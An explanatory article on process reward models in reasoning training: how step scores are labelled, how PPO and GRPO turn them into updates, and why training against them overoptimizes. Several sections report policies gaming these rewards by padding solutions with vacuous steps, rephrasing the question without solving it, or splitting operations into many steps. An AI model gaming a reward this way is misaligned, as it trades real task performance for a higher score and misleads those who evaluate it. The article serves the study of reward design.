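# Overoptimization of process reward models in reasoning training

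## Process reward models and how they enter reasoning training

A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and a solution in progress and scores each step of the reasoning. Early PRMs scored mathematics, where a language model writes out its working line by line and one bad line can ruin the rest. Researchers use PRMs to pick the best of several finished solutions and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. Overoptimization arises in reinforcement learning, where the step scores can keep rising if training goes on long enough, while the share of correct answers stalls or falls.

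### Three rewards for one solution

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its labelling with a small problem that also shows what a PRM adds to other kinds of reward. The problem is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The table compares a correct four-step solution with one that goes wrong in step 3, where the 7 should have become 14. The scores are illustrative.

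| | Correct solution | Score | Solution with a slip | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Numerator x, denominator 3x − 7 | 0.98 | Same | 0.98 |
| Step 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.97 | Same | 0.97 |
| Step 3 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.95 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.08 |
| Step 4 | x = 14 | 0.96 | x = 7 | 0.05 |
| Outcome reward model | | 0.93 | | 0.10 |
| Verified outcome reward | | 1 | | 0 |

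The PRM returns four numbers, each an estimate of the probability that the reasoning is sound up to that point. Step 4 of the flawed solution follows correctly from step 3 but still scores low. This scoring follows the convention in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), where labels record whether all the steps so far are correct. Comparing whole solutions requires choosing an aggregation rule, which turns the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives 0.87 for the correct solution here and 0.004 for the flawed one.

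An outcome reward model (ORM) is also a learned model, but it gives one score to the whole solution, and its training labels record only whether the final answer was right, not which step went wrong. A verified outcome reward uses a program instead of a learned model. The program compares the final answer with the reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which is the definition in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). For code, unit tests can check the solution instead.

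The verified reward can give full credit to flawed reasoning. The flawed solution would have earned the full reward of 1 if a second error, in step 4, had led it to the correct answer, x = 14. Uesato and colleagues report a real case in which the model writes "there are 2 days in a day" while solving a word problem about face masks, yet gets the right total. A PRM can give such a step a low score, but its predictions can also be wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs reintroduce, at the level of steps, the vulnerability to gaming that automatic answer checks had removed at the level of outcomes.

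A discriminative PRM outputs only a number for each step, while a generative PRM writes its judgement as text, sometimes with reasons, and a program extracts the score. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find that generative PRMs are often better at selecting solutions but usually take longer to run. The two terms are not used quite consistently. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) calls Lightman and colleagues' PRM generative because it learns by predicting a token that marks a step as correct, while Liu, Xu and colleagues class it as discriminative because it outputs only a score. The labels for either kind come from human graders or, more cheaply, from sampling many continuations of a step and counting how many reach the right answer.

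### From scores to training updates

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. In each round of the basic loop, the policy writes several solutions to every problem in a batch, and a reward model or a checking program scores them. The algorithm then works out which stretches of text did better than expected and updates the policy to make those stretches more probable and the others less probable. The updated policy writes the solutions for the next batch.

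The return at a given step is the total reward that training credits from that step to the end of the solution. A baseline is an estimate of the expected return, and the advantage is the return minus the baseline. A step is "better than expected" when its advantage is positive, and training then makes it more likely. A negative advantage makes a step less likely, so a step with a good score can still become less likely if the baseline was higher. Deciding how much of the reward each step receives is the problem of credit assignment.

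The two algorithms that recur in this field, PPO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, 2017) trains a second network, the value network or critic, to predict the return from any point in a solution. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that it is hard to train when only the last token of a solution carries a reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has no critic. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, subtracts that average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, each correct one gets an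 advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Both algorithms also use clipping to discourage large changes to the policy's probabilities from a single batch.

*DeepSeekMath* gives a version of GRPO for verdicts on whole solutions and another for step scores. With one reward per solution, every token receives the same advantage. With step scores, the algorithm normalises all the scores in the group together, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Applied to a group that holds just the two solutions above, the formulas give:

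| | Correct solution, verified answer | Slip, verified answer | Correct solution, step scores | Slip, step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | +1 | −1 | +2.27 | −2.27 |
| Step 2 | +1 | −1 | +1.67 | −2.88 |
| Step 3 | +1 | −1 | +1.09 | −3.46 |
| Step 4 | +1 | −1 | +0.56 | −1.77 |

The heaviest penalty now falls on step 3, where the mistake is, as it should. But step 2 is the same correct line in both solutions, and its two advantages still sum to a negative number, which pushes its probability down. This happens because the baseline is a single average over all steps in the group, regardless of position. A well-trained critic would supply a separate baseline at each point. Step scores locate an error more precisely than a score for the answer does, but how that information affects training depends on the algorithm that turns the scores into updates.

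Another term, the KL penalty, limits how far the policy's output probabilities move from those of a reference model, usually the model that training started from. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, write the whole objective in a form that fits much of the work on PRMs in training:

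J(θ) = E[ α · Σₖ r(q, p₍ₖ₎) + Correct(q, s) − β · log( π_θ(s|q) / π_ref(s|q) ) ]

Here q is the problem, s is the solution, and p₍ₖ₎ is the solution up to its k-th step. The function r is the PRM's step score, Correct is the verified outcome reward, π_θ is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model. The weights α and β set how much the step scores and the KL penalty count, respectively. E is the average over problems and the policy's solutions to them. The policy trains on verified answers alone if α is zero, and on the PRM alone if the Correct term is removed.

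In their runs, Gao and colleagues gave step scores a weight of 1, a correct answer a weight of 5 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.1. With these weights, the correct solution in the example would earn 3.86 + 5 = 8.86 before the penalty, and the flawed one would earn 2.08. A correct answer is worth as much as five steps with a perfect score, which seems enough to outweigh the step scores in a four-step solution.

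### Why a reward for every step looked attractive

A verified outcome reward gives a single score for a long reasoning solution, which provides little information on hard problems. Lightman and colleagues argue that most of a model's solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labeling one more of them wrong conveys little, whereas a step-level label shows how many steps were right and where the first mistake occurred. The difficulty is greater with GRPO. If all eight solutions in a group fail, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Step scores would still distinguish a solution that went wrong in its last line from one that started from a misreading of the question.

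Some early training results supported the idea. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with step scores outperformed GRPO with one score per solution on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But both versions used learned reward models, so the comparison does not test whether step scores beat rewards from verified answers.

There was also a safety argument for process supervision. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work of Lightman and colleagues, presented step-level reward as having an alignment benefit because it trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. The paper itself raises the danger of exploitation for outcome-based reward, since outcomes are an imperfect proxy for good behaviour and a model might learn to game them. That worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to any learned score, including a PRM's, once a policy trains against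 it.

Most of the early evidence on process reward models (PRMs) came from choosing among finished solutions, so it revealed little about the effects of training against a PRM. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task, using grade-school word problems. For most of their results, a reward model ranked 96 complete solutions per problem. They also trained policies. In one variant, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each next step, the PRM picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the resulting solutions. They ran five rounds of this and kept the best model, which is light optimization pressure by later standards. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder competition problems and far more data, with about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their PRM, choosing among 1,860 solutions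 to each problem, picked one with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On newer science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 61.3% for a majority vote. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that generated the solutions, calling this a natural next step that they deliberately left out. OpenAI's announcement is easy to misread on this point because it described training a model by rewarding each correct step.

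### Choosing solutions and changing them

When a PRM is used only for selection, it ranks solutions from a fixed policy, and its mistakes matter only if the pool happens to contain a bad solution that it overrates. In training, the PRM's scores also change the policy. If the PRM overrates some kind of step, solutions with that step get higher advantages, so the policy writes more of them and the next batch contains more. The policy can end up producing text unlike anything in the PRM's training data, where the PRM's scores are least reliable.

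Suppose the policy has a habit that fools the PRM and appears in one out of every 100,000 solutions. When selecting from a pool of 1,860 solutions, the chance of encountering it is under 2%. Gao and colleagues trained their smaller models on batches of 8,192 solutions, so the habit would appear about once every twelve batches, and each appearance with a positive advantage would make it more likely to recur. Over a long enough run, the policy could learn to specialise in it.

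Overoptimization can also occur when a reward model is only used to select among solutions, though it is milder. On the easiest problems in their test set, Lightman and colleagues found that the ORM did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because larger pools included wrong answers that it scored highly. The PRM held up on the same pools. This is good evidence that the PRM is robust to search over a fixed model's solutions, but no evidence that it would withstand a policy that has adapted to it over thousands of updates. Gao and colleagues later found that reward models that do well in selection may not help in training, and may even do harm. The survey by Liu and colleagues similarly concludes that PRMs often beat ORMs at choosing among multi-step solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is much less clear.

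Reward hacking is gaining reward through behaviour that the reward was not meant to encourage, and it is visible in individual solutions. Overoptimization is training against a learned reward past the point where a higher score means better performance. It appears over the course of training, when the PRM's average score keeps rising but accuracy on held-out problems stops rising. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes overoptimization to the learned reward being at best a proxy for the real objective. *VeriGate* (2026) applies this point to PRMs, whose systematic errors a policy can exploit without reasoning any better.

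The KL penalty is the standard way to limit overoptimization. In the combined objective with β at 0.1, a solution that the policy has become a thousand times as likely to write as the reference model incurs a penalty of about 0.69, which is less than the reward for a single well-scored step. The penalty also depends only on how far the policy's probabilities have moved, so it is the same for a change that solves more problems as for an equally large change that only raises the PRM's score.

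## How step scores are learned and where they go wrong

A PRM learns from labelled steps, so its mistakes begin with the labels. The labels come from people, sampled continuations of a solution, another language model, or indirectly from final answers. Labels from different sources differ on which steps are good, partly because the sources do not all measure the same thing.

### Two meanings of a step score

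A high step score can mean that the step is correct, or that a solution continuing from it will probably reach the right answer. Suppose a solution to the earlier fraction problem, whose answer is 14, has reached x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The table shows two possible next steps and how many of eight sampled continuations from each end in 14. The counts are illustrative.

| Next step | Correct? | Continuations that reach 14 |
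|---|---|---|
| 2/5 is more than 1/2. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7). | No | 8 of 8 |
| Squaring both sides gives x²/(3x − 7)² = 4/25. | Yes | 3 of 8 |

The claim that 2/5 exceeds 1/2 is false, but no later line uses it, so it doesn't affect the answer. Squaring is valid, but it introduces another solution, x = 14/11, which makes the original fraction −2/5, and a weak model will sometimes report that instead. The squaring step therefore scores higher than the false claim on correctness but lower on future success.

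Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name PRM for models that judge whether a step is correct. They use "value models" for those that estimate the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note that some papers define PRMs as value functions, and the survey by Liu and colleagues counts both kinds as PRMs. The value estimate is arguably more useful for picking the solution most likely to be right, but as a training reward it rewards a false claim when the solution is still likely to reach the correct answer.

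### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset remains the main source of human step labels. Labellers saw a problem, its final answer and a model's solution, but no reference solution. They marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. The label is meant to record correctness. When scoring solutions, the researchers got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive, so a true statement that makes no progress counts as a good step.

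The problem with that choice was already visible during data collection. In an early phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps" that sounded reasonable but made little progress. People judged these steps, so the weakness lies in the definition of a good step, and even a PRM that reproduced the labels perfectly would have it.

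In the later phase, labellers read whole solutions and stopped at the first negative step, so the dataset has almost no examples of what follows a mistake. The researchers also favoured wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly, and only 13.2% of the solutions from this phase end in a correct answer. This is a sensible way to find a PRM's errors, but it can only find errors on the kinds of solutions that one fixed generator produces.

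Human labels also become less reliable as problems get harder. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical Olympiads. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution. The researchers accepted a label once three annotators agreed and discarded the solution if no three of five agreed, which happened about 30% of the time. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the correct grade-school solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones in the hardest subset, Omni-MATH.

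On ProcessBench, a model must identify the earliest wrong step in a solution or declare the solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that declares every solution correct scores zero.

### Monte Carlo labels

Monte Carlo labelling needs only problems with known answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cut a solution off after each step, had a language model complete it N = 8 times, and checked the answers. They defined two labels:

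hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (completions that reach the right answer) / N

The paper trains its PRM on hard labels for about 440,000 solutions. Hard and soft labels both estimate future success, and the paper acknowledges that defining quality this way introduces some noise.

The noise can be large. Suppose a step is wrong but each completion still has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, perhaps because the model notices the slip or makes a second error that cancels it. All eight completions fail with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so the wrong step has about a 57% chance of being labeled "correct". Sampling more completions makes this worse, raising the probability to about 97% with 32 completions. A soft label would instead approach 0.1, but the label for a correct step on a hard problem might too.

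Requiring more successes has its own cost, as the table shows for eight completions.

| Chance that each completion succeeds | Labelled correct if 1 or more succeed | If 2 or more succeed | If 4 or more succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 94% | 74% | 19% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 99% | 83% |

Requiring four successes rejects almost every wrong step in the 10% row. But if the 30% row represents a correct step on a hard problem, the same rule labels it as wrong four times out of five. Zhang and colleagues tried the whole range of thresholds and found that PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, so they kept the threshold at one success.

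A completion that reaches the right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found a flawed step in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on grade-school problems, 18.8% on competition problems from the MATH dataset, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Step labels based on final answers are therefore least trustworthy on the hardest problems, where step scores were supposed to help most.

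*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which applies Monte Carlo labelling to writing software tests, suggests a moderate overall error rate. Researchers reviewed 450 labels by hand and corrected 46 (10.2%). That does not contradict the 57%, which applies only to wrong steps that a model can recover from. The labelling rule was also stricter. It compared a step's success rate with that of the text before it or, when that wasn't possible, required at least half the completions to succeed.

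### Labels from another language model

A language model can also grade the steps of a solution directly. Each label is then the model's judgment of whether the step is correct, so no known answer is needed. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had one model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They also labelled 788 steps without seeing the model's verdicts. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that the grading model makes every time.

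Showing the grader the reference answer also helped, but slightly less than voting did. PRMs trained on single checks without the answer reached an F1 of 63.9 on ProcessBench. Adding the reference answer raised that to 66.4, and step-by-step voting without it raised it to 67.5. Rahman and colleagues say the answer helped less because a grader that had it tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that did not.

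Gadetsky and colleagues insert "correct" and "incorrect" marks after the steps, instead of using written verdicts, and use the probabilities that a language model assigns to these marks to decide where the first error most likely lies. Judging several solutions together made the labels more reliable. However, the joint score could be very high when the labels put the first error at the same position in every solution, regardless of where the errors really were, so the researchers had to add a correction. This was a small case of reward hacking in the training of the PRM, before any policy was involved.

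Some steps are hard to grade because the criterion is vague. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies systems that search for documents before answering a question. Its researchers agreed with 84% of the automatic step labels in a sample of 50 runs. They also compared the labels with a stronger model's, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the label depended on whether the text added useful new information. Reasoning made up only 10% of the compared steps, but it makes up nearly all the steps in mathematics.

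### Step scores from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid step labels altogether. They train an ORM whose score for a whole solution y is a ratio of probabilities under two language models:

r(y) = β · log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π_φ is the model being trained as a reward model (not the policy), π_ref is a frozen reference model, and β is a scaling constant. Training raises r(y) for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the rest. Since a language model builds up the probability of a text piece by piece, the score splits into one term per step:

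rₜ = β · log( π_φ(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) )

where yₜ is step t and y₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. With β = 0.05, the value in their experiments, a step that π_φ finds ten times as likely as π_ref does scores about +0.12, and a step that it finds a tenth as likely scores about −0.12. The step scores add up to the score of the whole solution. Yuan and colleagues call this an implicit PRM.

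They support it with a proof about Qₜ, the sum of the step scores up to step t:

Qₜ = β · log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ]

E is the average over completions that the reference model might write from that point. Qₜ approaches the average final score when β is very large and the best attainable final score when β is very small, so it falls between the quantities that soft and hard Monte Carlo labels estimate. But the equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it guarantees only that the step scores are consistent with the score for the whole solution, not that this score is right.

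Implicit PRMs are appealing in practice because they avoid the computation needed to label each step. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 extra completions, and Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting labels this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. Their implicit PRM was also better at picking the best of 64 solutions than their own reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*. However, because implicit PRMs learn from outcome labels, a flawed solution with a correct answer is treated as a good example throughout. When Zhang and colleagues tested two public implicit PRMs, called EurusPRM, on ProcessBench, both had an F1 of about 31 and marked more than half of the correct grade-school solutions as containing errors.

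### What the choice of labels does to a PRM

Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, compared labelling methods by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on different labels. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and in a best-of-8 test, where it chose among eight solutions to each problem in seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
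|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same new solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests, with the human-labeled PRM best at finding errors and worst at picking answers. None of the four PRMs picked answers better than a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The Monte Carlo and judge labels were applied to identical solutions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the labels. PRM800K, the human-labeled dataset, also contains different solutions from a different generator, so the human labels may not explain all of its lead in finding errors. Even so, it led with less than a third of the data, and it also led on Olympiad problems although its labels cover only MATH problems.

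The researchers then kept only the solutions for which Monte Carlo and judge labels put the first error in the same place, about 40% of the 860,000. The two methods therefore disagreed on most of the data, although that alone does not show which one was wrong. A PRM trained on the remaining 40% found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. Hard and soft labels did about equally well on the noisy data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering.

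Their study also found that several PRMs had drifted towards judging the final answer. If a PRM checks reasoning, its lowest score should usually fall on the step where the reasoning goes wrong. For four public PRMs, including the two EurusPRM models and *Math-Shepherd*'s, the lowest score fell on the last step, which normally states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the practice of tuning PRMs for best-of-N selection, where only the answer counts. Monte Carlo labelling offers a more direct explanation for some of these models. After the last step there is nothing left to complete, so its label depends only on whether the answer is right, and lucky completions cannot corrupt it as they can the label of every earlier step.

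A PRM that has drifted this far behaves much like an ORM. On ProcessBench solutions with flawed reasoning but a correct answer, *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM located the error 13.9% of the time on average across the four subsets. The Qwen team's best PRM, trained on filtered labels, located it 58.1% of the time. That average gives the seven grade-school cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, and the figure rises to about 66% when all the cases are pooled. Even this PRM would therefore misjudge roughly a third of these solutions, where a check on reasoning matters most because a verified outcome reward already catches wrong answers.

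### How good PRMs are now

When Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024, the best existing open PRM had an F1 of 42.1 on it. A PRM they trained on PRM800K reached 56.5. General language models prompted to find the error did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues raised the best PRM score to 73.5 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 78.3 with a 72-billion-parameter model.

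Discriminative PRMs seem to have improved slowly since then. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still found the Qwen team's PRM the strongest overall in its comparison, although its own method did better on the MATH subset. A PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1 in the same test. Prompted general models have improved greatly since o1-mini, so the 87.9 from 2024 is a poor guide to what a large model can do today. But a grader for reinforcement learning has to score every solution in every batch, which gives small, fast PRMs a practical advantage that ProcessBench does not measure.

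### Where one step ends

Step scoring assumes that a solution can be divided into steps. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their generator to put each step on a new line. Zheng and colleagues used solutions from twelve models and found that line breaks were unreliable step boundaries, because some models broke their working into fragments too short to judge, while others put several inferences in one paragraph. They had a language model divide the solutions again before annotation. A training run could do the same. If it instead relies on the policy's own line breaks, the policy controls how many steps the PRM scores.

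Outside mathematics, what counts as a step is a design choice. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) includes both the division into steps and the scores in its definition of a PRM. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, defines a step as an action with its objects and parameters, such as a temperature or a duration. An early mistake in a protocol does not automatically make later steps wrong, but a scheme in which each label covers all the steps so far would mark them all as wrong. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several fields, lets a good step correct an earlier mistake. It also has a separate "OK" label for steps that are correct but redundant, such as "Good job!" Scores from PRMs built on different rules are not comparable, even when they all run from 0 to 1.

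### When the policy changes

Reinforcement learning shifts the policy's solutions away from those the PRM was trained on. Liu and colleagues find that reward models, especially discriminative ones, often lose accuracy when problem difficulty or reasoning format changes. A policy can change its reasoning format considerably during a single training run.

Another problem with scoring future success is that the right score depends on which model finishes the solution. Zheng and colleagues object that Monte Carlo labels reflect the model that wrote the completions and may not hold for another model's steps. In the earlier example, squaring both sides scored 3 out of 8 because the model often reported the wrong root. Once a policy has learned to check its roots, the right score for the same step might be 8 out of 8, but the PRM would still score it near 3 and discourage a method that now works.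 Correctness labels do not go out of date in this way, though a PRM trained on them can still score unfamiliar text wrongly.

Labelling the policy's new solutions would address both problems, but labels are expensive and retraining can be unstable. Lightman and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small PRM that selected data for labelling. They could not diagnose the instability they saw, and the resulting reward models were no better.

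Gao and colleagues give an example of a PRM with automatic labels scoring a policy that has moved away from the PRM's training data. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote "Understand pattern" as a step, which scored 0.98 despite containing no mathematics. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji and received low but still positive scores, between 0.12 and 0.20.

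## Why adding or averaging step scores rewards extra steps

If step scores are summed, a step that scores only 0.12 still adds 0.12 to the return, so the policy can increase its return by writing more steps, whether or not they help solve the problem. Averaging puts a ceiling on the reward, but the policy can still raise the average score of a solution that contains a mistake by adding trivial correct steps. Both effects can occur even when the PRM makes no errors, because a true but useless step counts as correct.

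### The arithmetic of a sum

With the weights that Gao and colleagues used, and leaving out the KL penalty, a solution with K steps earns

return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K + 5 · Correct

where r₁ to r_K are the step scores and Correct is the verified outcome reward, as before. Six padding steps at 0.95 earn 5.7, more than the answer does. In the earlier fraction example, the correct solution earned 8.86 and the flawed one 2.08. Eight padding steps at 0.95 lift the flawed solution to 9.68. They would have to come before the mistake, because a PRM that judges all the steps so far should give low scores to everything after it. But low scores only slow the process down. At 0.15 per step, 46 extra steps after the mistake are enough.

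Giving the answer more weight only raises the number of padding steps needed to outscore it. If a correct answer earned 50 instead of 5, it would take 53 padding steps. The only effective limit on padding is the maximum solution length, and 8,192 tokens leaves room for about 800 steps of ten tokens each. The KL penalty, at a weight of 0.1, is too small to change this.

The policy could collect both rewards by solving the problem and padding the solution, but when solutions are long, trying to solve the problem puts the scores of later steps at risk. Suppose 50 padding steps will follow the next step, each scoring 0.95 if everything before it is correct and 0.05 if not. A real attempt at the next step, with a 20% chance of a mistake, then lowers their expected total by 0.2 × 50 × 0.9 = 9, nearly twice the reward of 5 for a correct answer. A vacuous step, which claims nothing useful, avoids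 this risk. The policy also has more trouble learning from the answer reward, because a difference of 5 is hard to detect when returns vary by tens of points with the number of steps.

Scores that estimate future success have the same weakness. If a strong model can solve a problem 90% of the time from the question alone, it can still do so after someone restates the question, so the restatement correctly scores 0.9. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained policies on success estimates from strong models, and the policies only rephrased the question and did not solve it. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) notes more generally that a reward based on the success rate after each step is never negative, so it cannot penalise a step that achieves nothing.

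### An older problem in reinforcement learning

Researchers saw this problem long before they trained language models on step scores. In a case from 1998, an agent that received extra reward while learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop and collected the reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" of this sort to extra rewards that are not potential-based. A potential-based reward equals the change in some quantity, such as closeness to the goal, so (discounting aside) a loop that ends where it began earns nothing overall. Summing step scores adds the full score at every step, so steps that go in circles still increase the total.

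*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example from imitation learning, in which an agent earns reward for behaving like an expert. The expert reaches the goal in two moves. An agent taking a detour makes the first move, goes back, and then makes both moves. The backward move earns nothing, but the detour still earns about 1.06 in total, compared with the expert's 0.77, because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. These totals include a discount of 0.99 per move. The direct route would earn more only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the last one, and in the example it is 63%. Kostrikov and colleagues call an always-positive reward an implicit "survival bonus", because the agent gains by delaying the end of the task.

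### What happened when a policy trained on the sum

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with PPO and tested it on the MATH competition problems. They built the PRM from the same model and trained it on hard Monte Carlo labels, using eight completions per step from a 7-billion-parameter model. Every trained policy received a verified outcome reward, which the paper calls the success reward. The table gives test accuracy with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and with random sampling from the model's probabilities.

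| Reward in training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampling accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success reward + ORM score | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Success reward + step scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success reward + normalised step scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Success reward + normalised step scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |

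Training for one epoch (a single pass through the training problems) with summed step scores cut greedy accuracy to less than half of its starting value. The paper reports an early epoch because performance got worse in later ones. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token each time, also became less accurate than sampling from the model, although it had been more accurate before training. This suggests that the model had come to write extra steps by default.

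The ORM's score counts once per solution, so extra steps earn nothing. In the run with the ORM, accuracy and solution length stayed close to those of the run with the success reward alone, which shows that adding a learned reward does not by itself ruin training. Comparing the ORM run with the PRM run does not isolate the effect of summing, because the two models also learned from different labels.

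When step scores were summed, the number of steps and the length of solutions both rose significantly. The text became emptier during this step inflation. In the solution quoted earlier, "Understand pattern" scored 0.98. The next steps were to find known numbers, establish a formula, plug numbers into it and solve. They scored between 0.93 and 0.97, although none of them contained any mathematics. The solution trailed off into steps such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing" and earned a return of 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1 and a correct answer adds 5, it must have had at least 142 steps. The answer accounts for at most 3.4% of the return.

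Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, delayed the damage. After normalisation, a step adds to the return only if its score is above average. Vacuous steps can easily score above average when real steps are harder to get right. The policy trained this way seemed fine after two epochs, but its accuracy dropped sharply from the third, so a short run might not reveal the problem. This may partly explain why *DeepSeekMath* reported a benefit from step scores, although it also used different models and reward models.

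### The arithmetic of a mean

Dividing the sum of the step scores by the number of steps, K, only partly fixes this problem. Gao and colleagues call this length normalisation. The resulting mean cannot exceed 1 however long the solution gets, and a near-empty step that scores 0.15 now lowers the reward. But any step that scores above the current mean still raises it. The table shows how adding padding steps that score 0.95 affects the two solutions from the fraction example.

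| Padding steps added | Mean, correct solution | Mean, flawed solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

Under a mean, padding doesn't help a solution that is already good, because each added step scores 0.95, slightly below the solution's average. It raises only the flawed solution's score, since the mistake counts for less as the number of steps grows. Adding the same padding to both solutions leaves the difference between their sums unchanged but erases most of the difference between their means.

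Rahman and colleagues used a reward with a mean inside it:

reward = 0.4 · (k/n) + 0.6 · y

Here n is the number of steps, k is the number that a generative PRM marks as correct, and y is 1 if its final verdict is that the answer is right and 0 otherwise. A solution with 3 correct steps out of 5 earns 0.24 from the first part. Adding ten trivial correct steps makes it 13 out of 15, which earns 0.35. The gain of 0.11 is small compared with the 0.6 for a favourable verdict, and padding cannot raise the first part above 0.4.

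GRPO can amplify that small gain. Suppose all eight solutions in a group fail. Seven have 3 correct steps out of 5, and the eighth is padded to 15 steps, 13 of them correct. The padded solution gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. Under a verified outcome reward, one correct solution and seven failures would get the same advantages, so on problems the policy cannot yet solve, GRPO reinforces padding as strongly as it would reinforce a correct solution. Rahman and colleagues' policy learned to split simple operations into more and more steps under this reward.

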